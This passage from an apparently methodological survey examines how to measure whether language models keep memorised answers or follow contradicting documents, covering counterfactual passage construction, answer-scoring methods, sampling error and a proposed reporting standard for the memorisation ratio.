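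A closed-book filter solves the problem here only because both models keep every remembered answer at the same rate. Li and colleagues' results suggest that models would keep strong memories more often than weak ones. Suppose both models keep 40 per cent of strong memories and 10 per cent of weak ones. Model B has 200 memories, all strong. Model A has strong memories of the same 200 facts and weak memories of 600 others. Model B's ratio is 40 per cent. Model A keeps 80 strong memories and 60 weak ones, so its ratio is 140 / 800, or 17.5 per cent. Model B, which remembers fewer facts, therefore seems more likely to keep a remembered answer, although the two models would behave identically on any fact they remembered equally well.

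### Comparing models on shared questions

On the 200 facts that both models remember, each has a ratio of 40 per cent and the false difference disappears. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of filter to five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5. They kept exam questions in psychology, economics and health that every model answered correctly at least 80 per cent of the time without a document. Of 150 questions sampled, 142 were suitable for building a conflict, and 86 of those passed the filter.

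Repeating each question also guards against lucky guesses. In one part of the study, Luo and colleagues reduced some questions to two options and asked each five times. A model guessing at random would get at least four of the five right about 19 per cent of the time, but five models doing this would be very unlikely to all succeed on the same question.

The shared set is a smaller and less typical sample. With 86 questions and one response to each, a ratio of 30 per cent would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Adding a model can only shrink the set, which can be no larger than the number of facts the least knowledgeable model remembers. If Hossain and colleagues had required all their models to remember each later office-holder, they could have kept at most the 28.2 per cent of records that Qwen-2.5-1.5B retained. The remaining questions will also tend to be the ones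 that models remember best, so their ratios may be higher than those on a wider range of facts. In the second version of the example, the shared set leaves out the 600 weaker memories that only model A has.

Luo and colleagues' filter also excludes every wrong memory, because it requires correct answers. Wrong memories are difficult to include in a shared set because two models that are wrong about the same fact will often give different wrong answers. A document giving the correct answer would contradict both, but the tester would have to record each model's original answer separately.

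The remembered answers that come with an existing dataset may not match what newer models remember. Luo and colleagues warn against reusing those in ConflictQA, the dataset from Xie and colleagues' study, because they reflect what GPT-4 said when the dataset was built. For a comparison between models, it seems best to elicit the answers afresh and report two ratios for each model, one on all its own eligible items and one on the shared items, with the number of questions behind each.

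## Writing evidence that contradicts the model

Once a tester knows what a model remembers, they need a text that supports a different answer. They can edit an existing passage, have a language model write a new one, or find a genuine document that contradicts the model. This choice strongly affects how often the model follows the text, but so do the substitute answer and the prompt. In two studies that both used passages written by a language model, Llama2-7B followed the text about 97 per cent of the time in one and 1 per cent of the time in the other.

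### Swapping the answer in a real passage

Longpre and colleagues tried four kinds of entity substitution. The table illustrates them with the passage about the gates of heaven, which originally named Saint Peter as the guard.

| Swap | Guard named in the passage | Fluency (%) | Correctness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original passage) | Saint Peter | 98 | 91 |
| Same type | Mary Quant, a fashion designer | 84 | 82 |
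| Different type | The United Nations | 16 | not rated |
| Popularity-based | John Wayne | 98 | 87 |
| Alias | Simon Peter | 86 | 80 |

The same-type swap produced the main results, including the ratio of 27.1 per cent. For the popularity-based swap, the researchers ranked the people in Wikidata, a public database of facts, by monthly Wikipedia page views. They divided the list into five equal groups and drew a substitute from each. On questions with familiar answers, the T5 reader gave the substitute more often when it was popular.

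An alias swap creates no conflict because both names, such as Simon Peter and Saint Peter, refer to the same person. It therefore serves as a control for how much editing alone affects a model's answers. The reader still gave an answer that matched neither name at least 15 per cent of the time. Many of these answers were rewordings that exact match rejected, but others were real errors. The conflict therefore probably has little to do with some of the answers in the main experiment that matched neither name.

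The researchers rated the passages themselves, reading 80 to 100 of each kind. Fluency is the share of passages in which the new name fit grammatically. For correctness, the rater marked the words in the passage that answered the question, and the passage passed if they matched the expected answer. After a same-type swap, 18 per cent of passages failed this check, compared with 9 per cent of the originals. A model that does not give the substitute has therefore not always misread the passage, since a careful person might not have given it either.

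Part of the problem is that the types are broad. Measurements and head counts both count as numbers, so one altered passage gave the number of American farmers as "1000 sq metres". In another, the restaurant name El Pollo Loco, Spanish for "the crazy chicken", meant "Chile". The popularity-based swaps scored better, perhaps because that experiment only replaced people with other people.

### Clues left in the passage

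Replacing the answer in a passage leaves the rest of the text unchanged, even when the result is fluent. In an example from Xie and colleagues, a sentence names London instead of Washington, D.C. as the capital of the USA but goes on to mention the Washington Monument. ChatGPT still answered Washington, D.C.

Leftover clues could raise the memorisation ratio in two ways. The model may detect that the passage is inconsistent and give it less weight, as a suspicious human reader would. Or the surrounding words may just make the original answer more probable, as Calderon and colleagues' cues did, without the model detecting any inconsistency.

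*KARLA* (2026) describes a test set that avoids contradictions among the supplied facts by keeping an entity's name but replacing all its recorded facts with those of another entity of the same type. A person's new birthplace then comes with the nationality and occupation of someone who was really born there. The name may still trigger recall of the old facts, however. Some models reverted to the memorised answer even with the new facts in the prompt.

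### Passages written to support a false answer

Xie and colleagues had ChatGPT write the contradicting evidence from scratch. They chose a false answer from the same category, such as another capital city, if the model's remembered answer was right, and used the correct answer if it was wrong. ChatGPT then wrote a passage supporting that answer. In one passage, it wrote that Néma, a town in Mauritania, is the capital of the Kingdom of France and the site of the royal palace, and cited the French government's website as proof.

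An entailment program then discarded passages that did not clearly support the new answer. This last check removed 17 per cent of the remaining questions for GPT-4 and half for Vicuna-33B, so the passages that were left were probably clearer than the average passage ChatGPT wrote. *MAGIC* (2025) notes that researchers also combine the two methods, swapping the entity and then having a language model polish or paraphrase the result.

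The models in Xie and colleagues' study mostly adopted the answer in a single generated passage when it was the only evidence. When the only evidence was two passages contradicting the model's original answer, the memorisation ratio on PopQA was 3.7 per cent for ChatGPT, 8.9 per cent for GPT-4 and 15.8 per cent for Google's PaLM2, the highest of the eight models. Xie and colleagues also read 50 cases in which a model kept its original answer despite the generated evidence. In 34 of them, the passage was ambiguous, the new answer defied common sense or the question hinted at the original answer.

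The ratios were much higher when the models received one contradicting passage and one supporting passage, which they had written earlier to explain the remembered answer. They ranged from 43.0 per cent for ChatGPT to 65.4 for GPT-4. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias. However, a model that picked a passage at random would score 50 per cent, so ChatGPT's figure alone does not show a preference for its memory. The order of the passages also had a large effect on some models. Llama2-7B's ratio was 33.3 per cent when the supporting passage came first and 82.8 when it came second.

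Another experiment gives better evidence of such a preference. The researchers cut one passage down to just its answer and left the other intact. When they shortened the contradicting passage, ChatGPT chose that passage's answer in 18.8 per cent of responses, down from 56.7 per cent. Shortening the supporting passage made almost no difference, presumably because the model already had the missing details in its weights.

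Results with mixed evidence cannot be compared with an ordinary memorisation ratio, because the remembered answer appears in the prompt and a model can get it from there instead of from memory.

### Real documents that correct a wrong belief

Both methods so far mostly test a false text against a true memory, but retrieval systems are usually meant to correct a false memory with a true text. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, by Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues, tests this case with genuine passages. In one example, the model's memorised answer is that the inventor Nikola Tesla contracted malaria in 1873, and the document correctly gives the disease as cholera.

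Their procedure has three stages:

1. Ask every question closed-book and record the answer.
2. Remove the questions without a conflict. A program trained to recognise equivalent answers removes the correct ones. An entailment program then removes any answer that the document also supports, such as one that is merely too broad.
3. Ask the remaining questions with the document, and sort the responses into correct answers, remembered wrong answers and other wrong answers.

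The experiments used six question sets and five models, all from 2023 or early 2024. The share of questions that survived the second stage ranged from 14 per cent (Mixtral-8x7B on SearchQA) to 82 per cent (Llama2-7B on NewsQA). The table gives the results for Llama2-7B as percentages and the memorisation ratio calculated from them.

| Question set | Remembered answer kept | Correct answer | Other wrong answer | M_R |
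|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 1.4 | 79.6 | 19.0 | 1.7 |
| SQuAD | 0.4 | 90.3 | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| NewsQA | 0.8 | 72.0 | 27.1 | 1.1 |
| TriviaQA | 3.4 | 79.3 | 17.3 | 4.1 |
| SearchQA | 2.2 | 61.5 | 36.3 | 3.5 |
| HotpotQA | 1.3 | 79.6 | 19.0 | 1.6 |

Across the three models the paper covers in most detail, retention ranged from 0.1 to 6.2 per cent. About a fifth of responses were wrong in some other way, roughly ten times the share that kept the remembered answer. The memorisation ratio leaves out these other errors, so on SearchQA it is only 3.5 per cent even though the model got nearly 40 per cent of the questions wrong.

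Kortukov and colleagues conclude that models seldom ignore real documents, and that when they do, it is not a significant practical problem. Their figures support the first claim for the models they tested, but do not show that the models followed the documents because the documents were real. The study differs from Longpre and colleagues' in other ways, including which models were tested and whether the remembered answers were true. It also counts every wrong closed-book answer as a memory, including guesses, which a model would probably readily replace with the document's answer.

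### When the document contains the remembered answer

Kortukov and colleagues then examined the few cases in which a model had kept its wrong answer, and found that this answer was often in the document. One question was about the main performer at a Super Bowl halftime show. The model's closed-book answer was Beyoncé, who appears in the passage as a guest of the headliner, Coldplay. For Llama2-7B, the remembered answer appeared in the document in 32 to 88 per cent of the cases where the model kept it, depending on the question set, but in only 5 to 28 per cent of all cases. Its presence raised the chance that a model would keep its wrong answer by 4 to 11 percentage points.

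The researchers call this "parametric bias" and tested it by changing the documents:

- **Masking the remembered answer.** They blanked out the first part of the wrong answer wherever it occurred. Retention fell, by at most 1.8 points, but correct answers did not generally become more common. Most of the affected responses became other wrong answers.
- **Adding the remembered answer.** They put it after the passage under the label "Unrelated text". Llama2-7B's retention rose from 1.4 to 12.5 per cent on Natural Questions and from 0.4 to 12.0 per cent on SQuAD.

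A response that matches the remembered answer therefore does not show that the model ignored the document. A model that answers Beyoncé may have recalled the name, or it may have read the passage and picked the wrong performer. Beyoncé is a natural guess for a question about halftime shows, which could explain the mistake both here and in the closed-book round. The masking result suggests that poor reading explains some of the failures, as Kortukov and colleagues acknowledge. If memory had been the only obstacle, removing the tempting name should have produced more correct answers.

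The second test is harder to interpret because the added name may have reinforced the model's memory, or any extra name of the right kind may have been a distraction. Adding a wrong name that the model had not given before would help separate these effects.

Entity substitution largely avoids the problem by removing the original answer from the passage. With real documents, a tester should separately report cases where the remembered answer appears in the text.

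### Does coherence explain the gap between studies?

Xie and colleagues say their results differ from Longpre and colleagues' because models reject clumsily edited passages and accept coherent, well-written ones. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) adopts this explanation. It states that models in Longpre and colleagues' study ignored the document about 47 per cent of the time, while those in Xie and colleagues' study followed it about 96 per cent of the time.

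The 47 per cent is almost certainly a misreading. In Chen and colleagues' table, which quotes Longpre and colleagues' result, 47 per cent is the share of substitute answers and 17 per cent is the share of original answers. The 96 per cent matches ChatGPT's memorisation ratio of 3.7 per cent with two contradicting passages. The like-for-like comparison is between memorisation ratios of 27 and 3.7 per cent, or retention rates of 17 and about 4 per cent. The difference is still clear, but much smaller than the one Jeripity Venkata sets out to explain.

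*Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable* (2022) also seems to have misplaced a similar figure. It lists the T5 results as 20 per cent original, 33 per cent substitute and 47 per cent other. Those numbers would give a ratio of 38 per cent, but Longpre and colleagues reported 29.5 per cent on the training questions. If the substitute and other figures were swapped, the ratio would be 20 / 67, or about 30 per cent, which is close to the reported one.

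The best evidence for the coherence explanation comes from Xie and colleagues, who tested the same models on both kinds of text. The models, especially ChatGPT, GPT-4 and PaLM2, kept their remembered answers far more often with edited passages than with generated ones. But the comparison probably exaggerates the effect of ordinary entity substitution. Xie and colleagues swapped entities in each model's own account of its answer, so the rest of the text was exactly what the model associated with the original. The generated passages also differed in more than coherence, since they could repeat the new answer and cite invented authorities for it, as in the Néma example.

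Edited passages do not always produce high ratios. *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable* used Longpre and colleagues' method on 21,188 Natural Questions items that GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, had answered correctly closed-book. A later version of the model kept the original answer in 4.5 per cent of responses and gave the substitute in 85.4 per cent, a ratio of 5 per cent, which is close to ChatGPT's 3.7 per cent with fluent text. The prompt included 16 worked examples in which the substitute was the right response, and these must have lowered the ratio. Chen and colleagues also made crude swaps, and their readers trained on 20 or more passages had ratios of 3.6 per cent or less on Natural Questions.

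Fluent passages do not always produce low ratios either. Monea, Peyrard and colleagues (2023), in *A Glitch in the Matrix?*, built a dataset called Fakepedia by having GPT-3.5 write paragraphs in support of false facts. After automatic filtering, human annotators judged that 97 of 100 sampled paragraphs stated the false fact and did not support the true one. The models then chose between the passage's answer and the true one, and the table shows the percentage of times they chose the passage's answer.

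| Model | No instruction about sources | Told to use only the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 90 | 92 |
| Llama2-70B | 73 | 90 |
| Llama2-7B | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1 | 28 |

Mistral-7B and GPT-4 Turbo received the same paragraphs, so the quality of the writing cannot explain why they behaved so differently. The answer format also mattered. In a separate experiment, Llama2-7B completed a sentence instead of choosing an option, and it followed the passage 58.9 per cent of the time.

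Coherence probably affects the ratio, then, but it can't fully explain the gap between studies. Jeripity Venkata acknowledges that the paper's experiments did not vary the quality of the evidence, and recommends giving models edited and fluent passages about the same items.

### Implausible substitutes

Fakepedia also shows that a well-written passage can be hard to believe. Monea and colleagues started from facts that GPT2-XL, an older model, recalled easily. For each fact, they chose the four false answers of the right category to which the model gave the lowest probability. One paragraph describes iOS 8, the iPhone's operating system, as a Nintendo product. The prose is fluent, but the claim is improbable, and the paragraph still contains clues to the true answer, such as mentions of iPhones, iPads and a partnership with Apple.

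Random selection can produce equally strange substitutes. Jeripity Venkata found that some of the answers Llama 4 Maverick had not adopted were historically impossible. One made an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE the father of the American senator Rand Paul. Another credited *Breaking Bad*, a television series that began in 2008, to a director who had died decades earlier.

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) varied how plausible the false answers were. They collected 1,294 questions on six subjects, such as drug doses and Olympic records, and altered the answer in each document by different amounts. They multiplied most numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10 and shifted years by up to a century. They changed names slightly, significantly or comically, so Bob Green became Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

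Models adopted a document's answer less often the further it was from the truth. When asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, GPT-4o answered 20 milligrams without a document and 30, the correct figure, with the original document. When the dose in the document was changed to 45 milligrams, it gave that figure, but when the dose was changed to 300, it answered 20 again. In Longpre and colleagues' tests, replacing the answer in a document with one of a different type likewise raised the memorisation ratio on familiar questions, most of all when a name replaced a number.

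A single ratio from such a test depends on the mix of substitutes. When GPT-4o's closed-book answer was right and the document was wrong, the model kept its own answer in 32.7 per cent of responses and adopted the document's in 60.8 per cent, a ratio of 35 per cent. The ratio would presumably have been lower if all the alterations had been slight, and higher if all had been comical. Testers should therefore say how they chose their substitutes and, ideally, give results by degree of plausibility.

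*ClashEval* also helps to explain Kortukov and colleagues' low figures. When GPT-4o's closed-book answer was wrong and the document was right, its ratio was 4 per cent. Claude Opus also had a ratio of 4 per cent in that case, but 65 per cent when its own answer was right and the document was wrong. So the same model can have a high or low ratio depending on whether its answer or the document is true. This may be because true statements are more plausible, because wrong memories are weaker, or both. Weaker memories can't explain every case, since Jin and colleagues found that ChatGPT kept its wrong answers more often than its right ones.

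### Synthetic conflicts and retrieved text

A ratio measured on invented evidence is often meant to predict how a system will handle documents it retrieves. In *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024), Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues tested whether such predictions are justified. They took 1,329 claims from fact-checking sites and gathered up to five pieces of evidence for each, mostly through Google and Bing. Human annotators labelled whether each piece supported the claim, refuted it or was insufficient. The resulting dataset, DRUID, has 5,490 pairs of claims and evidence.

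The researchers compared the real evidence with two synthetic datasets, ConflictQA, from Xie and colleagues' study, and CounterFact, which consists of short statements made from templates. The real evidence was longer, contained more hedging and was less likely to mention the people and places in the claim. Half of the automatically retrieved pieces took no clear position or were insufficient to settle the matter, which rarely happens when a tester writes evidence to support a chosen answer.

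Conflicts with memory were also less common in the real evidence. Llama 3.1 8B's memory conflicted with 97 per cent of the supporting evidence in CounterFact, 71 per cent of the refuting evidence in ConflictQA and 58 per cent of the supporting evidence in DRUID. The DRUID figure excludes all the evidence that took no clear side.

Hagström and colleagues scored how far each piece of evidence moved a model's probabilities towards the verdict it supported. A negative score means that the model moved the other way, which they call "context-repulsion". Refuting evidence often caused context-repulsion in the synthetic datasets, especially ConflictQA, but rarely did in DRUID. Supporting evidence also had less influence in DRUID than in the synthetic datasets. The synthetic datasets therefore exaggerated both the models' resistance to refuting evidence and their compliance with supporting evidence,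 so no simple correction would turn a synthetic result into a realistic one.

Individual features of the text also predicted the response poorly. In ConflictQA, models used supporting evidence more when it shared many words with the claim, but this pattern did not hold in DRUID. The source of the evidence was a better predictor. Both models were more likely to follow refuting evidence from a fact-checking site, perhaps because such articles are direct and give several arguments.

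These results come from two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B, which judged claims instead of answering open questions. They are still a good reason not to treat a ratio from altered passages as an estimate of how often a working system will ignore its documents. Real evidence also has drawbacks, because it often lacks a definite competing answer and may contain the remembered one. *MAGIC* describes a similar trade-off in tests of contradictions between documents, where realistic conflicts offer limited coverage and those that are easy to mass-produce are often less natural.

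## Deciding which answer the model gave

The tester has to label each response as the original answer, the substitute answer or something else. A test can produce thousands of responses, so most researchers leave the labelling to a program. Every program makes mistakes, and its mistakes can change the ratio several-fold even when the model stays the same.

### Matching words

Exact match, which Longpre and colleagues used, rarely accepts a wrong answer but rejects many right ones. In one of their passages, "Hodgson" replaced the name of a baseball team, the Houston Astros. The model answered "the astros", which plainly means the original team, but exact match classed the answer as "other". It also rejected "Amsterdam" when the substitute was "New Amsterdam". Exact match fails more often with models that reply in full sentences, because "The answer is Germany" is not identical to "Germany".

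Substring matching looks for the reference answer anywhere in the response, so it works when the model replies in a full sentence. "The astros" would still fail, because it does not contain "Houston Astros", unless the tester had listed "Astros" as an alias. The method can also produce false matches, since "Niger" occurs inside "Nigeria" and "Germany, not Taiwan" contains both candidates. Jeripity Venkata requires a match to have at least six characters, which presumably prevents some accidental matches, but acknowledges that the rule can miss short surnames ("Nolan" has only five letters).

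The program also needs enough text to search. Fouilhé and colleagues limited every model to ten generated tokens and searched those for either candidate. They acknowledge that this limit disadvantages reasoning models, which normally write out intermediate steps before answering.

A third option is to give partial credit for shared words, usually with a score called F1. It combines the share of the response's words that are in the reference with the share of the reference's words that are in the response. "Astros" scores 0.67 against "Houston Astros", which seems fair. But "Georgia State University" scores 0.4 against "Louisiana State" only because both names contain "State", even though they are different institutions.

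### Matching meaning

Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, criticise F1 for falsely suggesting that correctness comes in degrees and for ignoring the question. They collected more than 23,000 human judgements of whether an answer was equivalent to or better than a reference answer, and trained a small language model, BEM (BERT matching), to reproduce them. Their definition is asymmetric, because an answer may add correct detail to the reference but may not leave out important detail.

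Kortukov and colleagues checked BEM against human labels before using it in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*. BEM agreed with the labels on 89 per cent of the pairs in Bulian and colleagues' data, compared with 55 per cent for exact match. On a set from HotpotQA, the figures were 92 and 22 per cent. These sets probably contain an unusual number of reworded answers, so exact match should do better in ordinary use.

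The choice of scorer had a large effect on their results. They reran the Llama2-7B test with exact match and without the entailment program that removes answers the document supports. On Natural Questions, the retention rate rose from 1.4 to 7.3 per cent and correct answers fell from 79.6 to 39.3 per cent, so the memorisation ratio rose from 1.7 to 15.7 per cent. (The changes listed in the paper are slightly different, apparently because it uses Mistral-7B's results as the baseline.) The main reason for the increase is that the study is meant to keep only questions the model gets wrong closed-book, but exact match also kept questions it had answered correctly in different words, such as "three" for "3". Those answers did not need to change when the model was given the document.

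According to the paper's definitions, BEM decided whether a response was correct in the main results, but a response counted as the remembered answer only if it matched the closed-book answer exactly. A model that said "Beyoncé" the first time and "Beyoncé Knowles" the second would not count as having kept its answer. Applying a stricter rule to the remembered answer than to the document's answer will push the ratio down.

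The effect was probably small. Kortukov and colleagues read 100 of Mixtral-8x7B's responses on Natural Questions that the program had classed as other wrong answers. Of these, 42 had the wrong format and 23 were correct, including 13 for which the dataset's label was wrong. Only four gave an answer that did not appear in the passage, so there were probably few remembered answers that the program missed, although the badly formatted responses could include some.

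Many recent studies use a general-purpose language model as the judge because it can interpret long replies and corrections, which the other methods handle badly. Luo and colleagues used one to decide whether a response pointed out the conflict between the document and the model's knowledge. In a control where the documents were meant to be correct, the judge still occasionally reported a conflict. They suggest that some of the generated documents contained imprecise claims, but the judge may also have been mistaken. A judge's own parametric knowledge could affect its verdict on a false answer, so giving it both candidate answers and asking which one the response gives, not which is true, is safer.

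### Comparing the two candidates' probabilities

A tester can also avoid reading the response altogether. Fouilhé and colleagues checked their substring results by calculating how probable the model found each candidate as the continuation of the prompt, and choosing the more probable one:

ŷ = argmax log P(y | prompt), where y is either the original or the substitute answer.

Comparing the probabilities the model assigns to each possible answer avoids problems with wording and length limits. But it requires access to those probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide. It can also favour short names, because the probability of a name is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

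More seriously, the probability method can't record any answer other than the memorised one or the document's. Across Fouilhé and colleagues' tests, the two methods agreed closely on how often models gave the memorised answer (a correlation of about 0.98) but less closely on how often they gave the document's answer (0.73), mainly because models sometimes wrote something else. The probability method assigns those cases to one of the two candidates, so coverage is always 100 per cent and the memorisation ratio equals the retention rate. Its ratios are comparable with those from written answers only if the written answers also had coverage close to 100 per cent.

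### What the other answers contain

Longpre and colleagues read 40 other answers for each of three kinds of swap, and another 40 from the extractive reader, which can only copy from the passage. The table gives the percentage of each type.

| Type of response | Same-type swap | Alias swap | Different-type swap | Same-type swap, extractive reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variant of the original answer | 7.5 | 40 | 2.5 | 10 |
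| Variant of the substitute answer | 12.5 | – | 7.5 | 25 |
| Another correct answer | 12.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | – |
| Another part of the passage | 17.5 | 27.5 | 22.5 | 65 |
| Invented answer | 47.5 | 15 | 65 | – |
| Unclassified | 2.5 | 15 | 0 | – |

Strict scoring explains only part of this group. After same-type swaps, eight of the 40 responses were variants of the original or the substitute. Another five were correct in a way the tester had not anticipated. For example, one passage named two universities a woman had attended, and the model gave the one that was not the substitute.

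Nearly half of these answers were inventions. Given the passage in which "El Pollo Loco" meant "Chile", the model answered "the oiled bird". This is much closer to the original answer, "The Crazy Chicken", than to anything in the passage, so it may be a garbled memory. If so, some answers classed as inventions were influenced by training. Inventions were even more common when the substitute was a different type of answer from the original, which Longpre and colleagues attribute to the implausibility of such substitutes. A model can apparently depart from the passage's answer without giving the remembered one, and the memorisation ratio does not count those cases.

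Alias swaps create no conflict, yet at least 15 per cent of responses to them were other answers. Two-fifths of the sample were harmless variants of the name, but more than two-fifths were invented or came from another part of the passage.

The extractive reader's results also show a flaw in the passages. Four of its 40 answers were variants of the original answer. This reader can only copy, so those variants must still have been in the text, evidently because the program that replaced the names missed them. A generative reader could copy them too, and a lenient scorer would then count the copied answer as memory.

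### Bounds on the ratio

The limits of 17 and 53 per cent calculated earlier for the T5 reader follow from a general rule. However the other answers ought to have been classified,

p_o ≤ M_R ≤ 1 − p_s,

and the distance between the limits is the share of other answers, which was 36 per cent for that reader.

Reading a sample narrows this range considerably. If the 40 same-type responses are typical of the 36 per cent, 2.7 points move to the 17 per cent of original answers and 4.5 to the 47 per cent of substitutes, and the ratio is 19.7 / 71.2, or about 28 per cent. Adding the other correct answers to the substitutes gives 26 per cent. The published figure is 27 per cent, so exact match seems to have changed it little, although 40 responses is a small sample.

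The upper limit, 1 − p_s, sometimes appears in place of the ratio. Many studies report how often a model follows the document, and it is tempting to subtract that figure from 100 and call the rest memory. In one of Jeripity Venkata's tests, in which models first committed to an answer, DeepSeek V3 followed the document in 53.4 per cent of responses and gave neither answer in 25.5 per cent. The first figure includes the "neither" responses in its denominator. The paper reports 144 to 150 items for each group of facts, and excluding those responses would have left DeepSeek with only about 110. The original answer therefore accounts for the remaining 21.1 per cent, and

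M_R = 21.1 / (21.1 + 53.4) ≈ 28 per cent,

whereas subtracting from 100 gives 46.6.

The error is much smaller for models that rarely gave a third answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the document in 85.1 per cent of responses to the same test and gave neither answer in at most 5.9 per cent. Its ratio was therefore between 10 and 14 per cent, while subtraction gives 14.9 per cent. Subtraction makes DeepSeek look about 32 points more reliant on memory than Claude, but the real gap is at most 19 points.

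Jeripity Venkata also checked whether the treatment of "neither" responses affected the study's main comparison, between well-known and obscure facts. Four versions of the analysis respectively excluded these responses, made them a third category, counted them as memory, and counted them as following the document. The difference between the two kinds of fact remained significant in all four versions for four of the five models, but disappeared in two versions for Gemini 2.5 Flash. This check is easy once the responses have labels, and more studies should include it.

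### Sampling error and repeated questions

Even with perfect labels, a ratio from a small test is imprecise. Its sample size includes only the responses that gave either the remembered answer or the answer in the text, so it can be much smaller than the number of questions.

One of Chen and colleagues' tests used 55 questions and took each substitute from a more recent answer to the same question. With every relevant passage altered, their reader gave the original answer in 14.55 per cent of responses and the substitute in 58.18 per cent. These are 8 and 32 responses, so the ratio is 8 / 40, or 20 per cent. The Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion, is

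(p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the ratio, n the number of counted responses and z = 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. Here p = 0.2 and n = 40, which gives

(0.248 ± 0.133) / 1.096,

or 10.5 to 34.8 per cent. This range covers only the luck of the draw in choosing questions. The 15 other answers add a separate uncertainty, with limits of 15 and 42 per cent.

Chen and colleagues compared these results with those for random substitutes on the same kind of question, and were surprised that realistic substitutes produced more original answers. The percentages for the random substitutes are consistent with a set of 43 questions, on which the model gave the original answer 2 times and the substitute 17 times. This gives a memorisation ratio of 10.5 per cent, with an interval from 3 to 31 per cent, so the difference on this subset could easily be due to chance.

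The same paper reports a ratio of 0.00 for the three questions in this subset whose answers had not occurred in the reader's training set. The reader gave the substitute for two of them and neither the original nor the substitute for the third, so the ratio is 0 / 2, with an interval from 0 to 66 per cent. Two answers are too few for a useful estimate, but the ratio appears in a table next to ratios from far larger groups.

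A large number of responses can also mislead if many concern the same fact. For their popularity test, Longpre and colleagues built five altered passages from each question. Fouilhé and colleagues' 47,299 prompts about capital cities cover only 218 countries, or about 217 prompts per country. If a model knows one capital very well, it will tend to give that answer whichever false capital is in the prompt, so its responses about that country are not independent.

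A common approximation for the effective sample size is n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of responses per question and ρ is the correlation between them. A correlation of 0.1 would reduce 47,299 prompts to the equivalent of about 2,100, and a correlation of 1 would reduce them to 218, the number of countries. This reduction matters more for drawing conclusions about facts in general than for describing these countries.

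One remedy is to resample whole questions. The tester draws questions at random with replacement, keeps all the responses to each, recalculates the ratio and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95 per cent of these ratios is the confidence interval. Luo and colleagues took a simpler approach, averaging repeated responses to each question before calculating their error bars.

### Hedges, corrections and answers from both sources

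So far each response has given a single answer, but many current models give more complicated responses. One of Luo and colleagues' questions describes a young man with a stab wound to the chest who needs pericardiocentesis, which drains fluid from around the heart. The false document recommends thoracentesis, which drains fluid from around the lungs. The user asks the model to update an emergency department's protocol with this document. The model could copy the error, correct it, copy it with a warning, or refuse. Substring matching would find both terms in many of these replies, and the memorisation ratio has no category for a reply that includes both answers.

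A model can keep the false claim out of the protocol by refusing the task or by doing it and correcting the claim. A scorer would probably label a correction as "original" and a refusal as "other". On tasks like this one, Claude Sonnet 5 refused more often than the other models, while GPT-5.4 more often did the task and corrected the claim. GPT-5.4 could therefore have a higher memorisation ratio than Claude even if both were equally good at keeping the false claim out.

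Refusing to choose may be the best response. Chen and colleagues argue that a system should not present a single answer when the passages it is given contradict each other, and they trained a separate program to detect such cases and abstain. The ratio leaves out abstentions, even when they are the responses the tester wants.

Luo and colleagues score the model's choice and its justification separately. In a multiple-choice version of their test, each model wrote a short justification and then chose an option. A program read the choice, and a judge decided whether the justification pointed out the conflict. Only about a third of responses did. Models that pointed it out were much more likely to keep their original answer, but some, especially Gemini and Qwen, noted the conflict and followed the document anyway. Luo and colleagues call this "flagged adoption". In "silent adoption", the model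 follows the document without comment. The ratio counts both as the substitute answer, although only flagged adoption gives the user a reason to check.

A tester should take the label from the final answer alone, since reasoning that weighs both candidates will contain both names. The tester should score the reasoning separately, because it can mention the conflict when the justification shown to the user does not. Gemini and the two open models, Qwen and DeepSeek, mentioned the conflict substantially more often in their reasoning than in that justification, while Claude did the opposite.

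How often models disclose a conflict also depends on how plausible the document is. In Luo and colleagues' open-ended tasks, models pointed out the conflict almost every time when the false document was very implausible, but only about a quarter of the time when it was highly plausible. A test with implausible documents will therefore probably produce more hedges and corrections, and so more responses that are hard to label, than one with plausible documents.

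### A minimal reporting standard

A published memorisation ratio should come with at least the following:

- **The three counts.** The numbers of original, substitute and other answers are enough to calculate the ratio, the retention rate, the coverage and the limits.
- **The scoring rule.** This includes any aliases, any length limit, and whether the program read the reasoning or only the final answer. The same rule should apply to both candidates.
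- **A hand check.** Someone should read a sample from all three groups and report how many labels were wrong and what the other answers were.
- **Hedges, refusals and two-source answers.** Each needs its own count, because they have different consequences for the user.
- **A confidence interval.** It should use only the counted responses and allow for several responses to one question. The number of distinct questions should appear beside it.

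Most of this fits on one line. For Chen and colleagues' 55 questions, the line would read: 8 original, 32 substitute and 15 other answers; memorisation ratio 20 per cent (95 per cent interval 10.5 to 34.8); coverage 73 per cent; limits 15 and 42 per cent.

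## Yes-no, multiple-choice and open questions

A question's format limits the answers a model can give, and so how many of them the memorisation ratio counts. A tester can ask whether a waitress in a picture is signing a bill, ask the model to pick her activity from a list of four, or ask what she is doing. Liu and colleagues asked about the same pictures in all three ways and got very different ratios.

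### The same pictures in three formats

Their test uses 374 images of scenes that contradict common sense, such as a chef making bread at the theatre or a bear mailing a letter in the woods. A program combined subjects, actions and places that rarely occur together, and an image generator drew the results. Human checkers kept 374 of about 830 images. Each image has three questions, 1,122 in all. For the waitress they are:

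- **Yes-no:** "Is the waitress in the kitchen signing a bill?"
- **Multiple-choice:** "What is the waitress doing in the kitchen?", with the options washing dishes, riding a bike, starting a fire and signing a bill.
- **Open:** the same question without the options.

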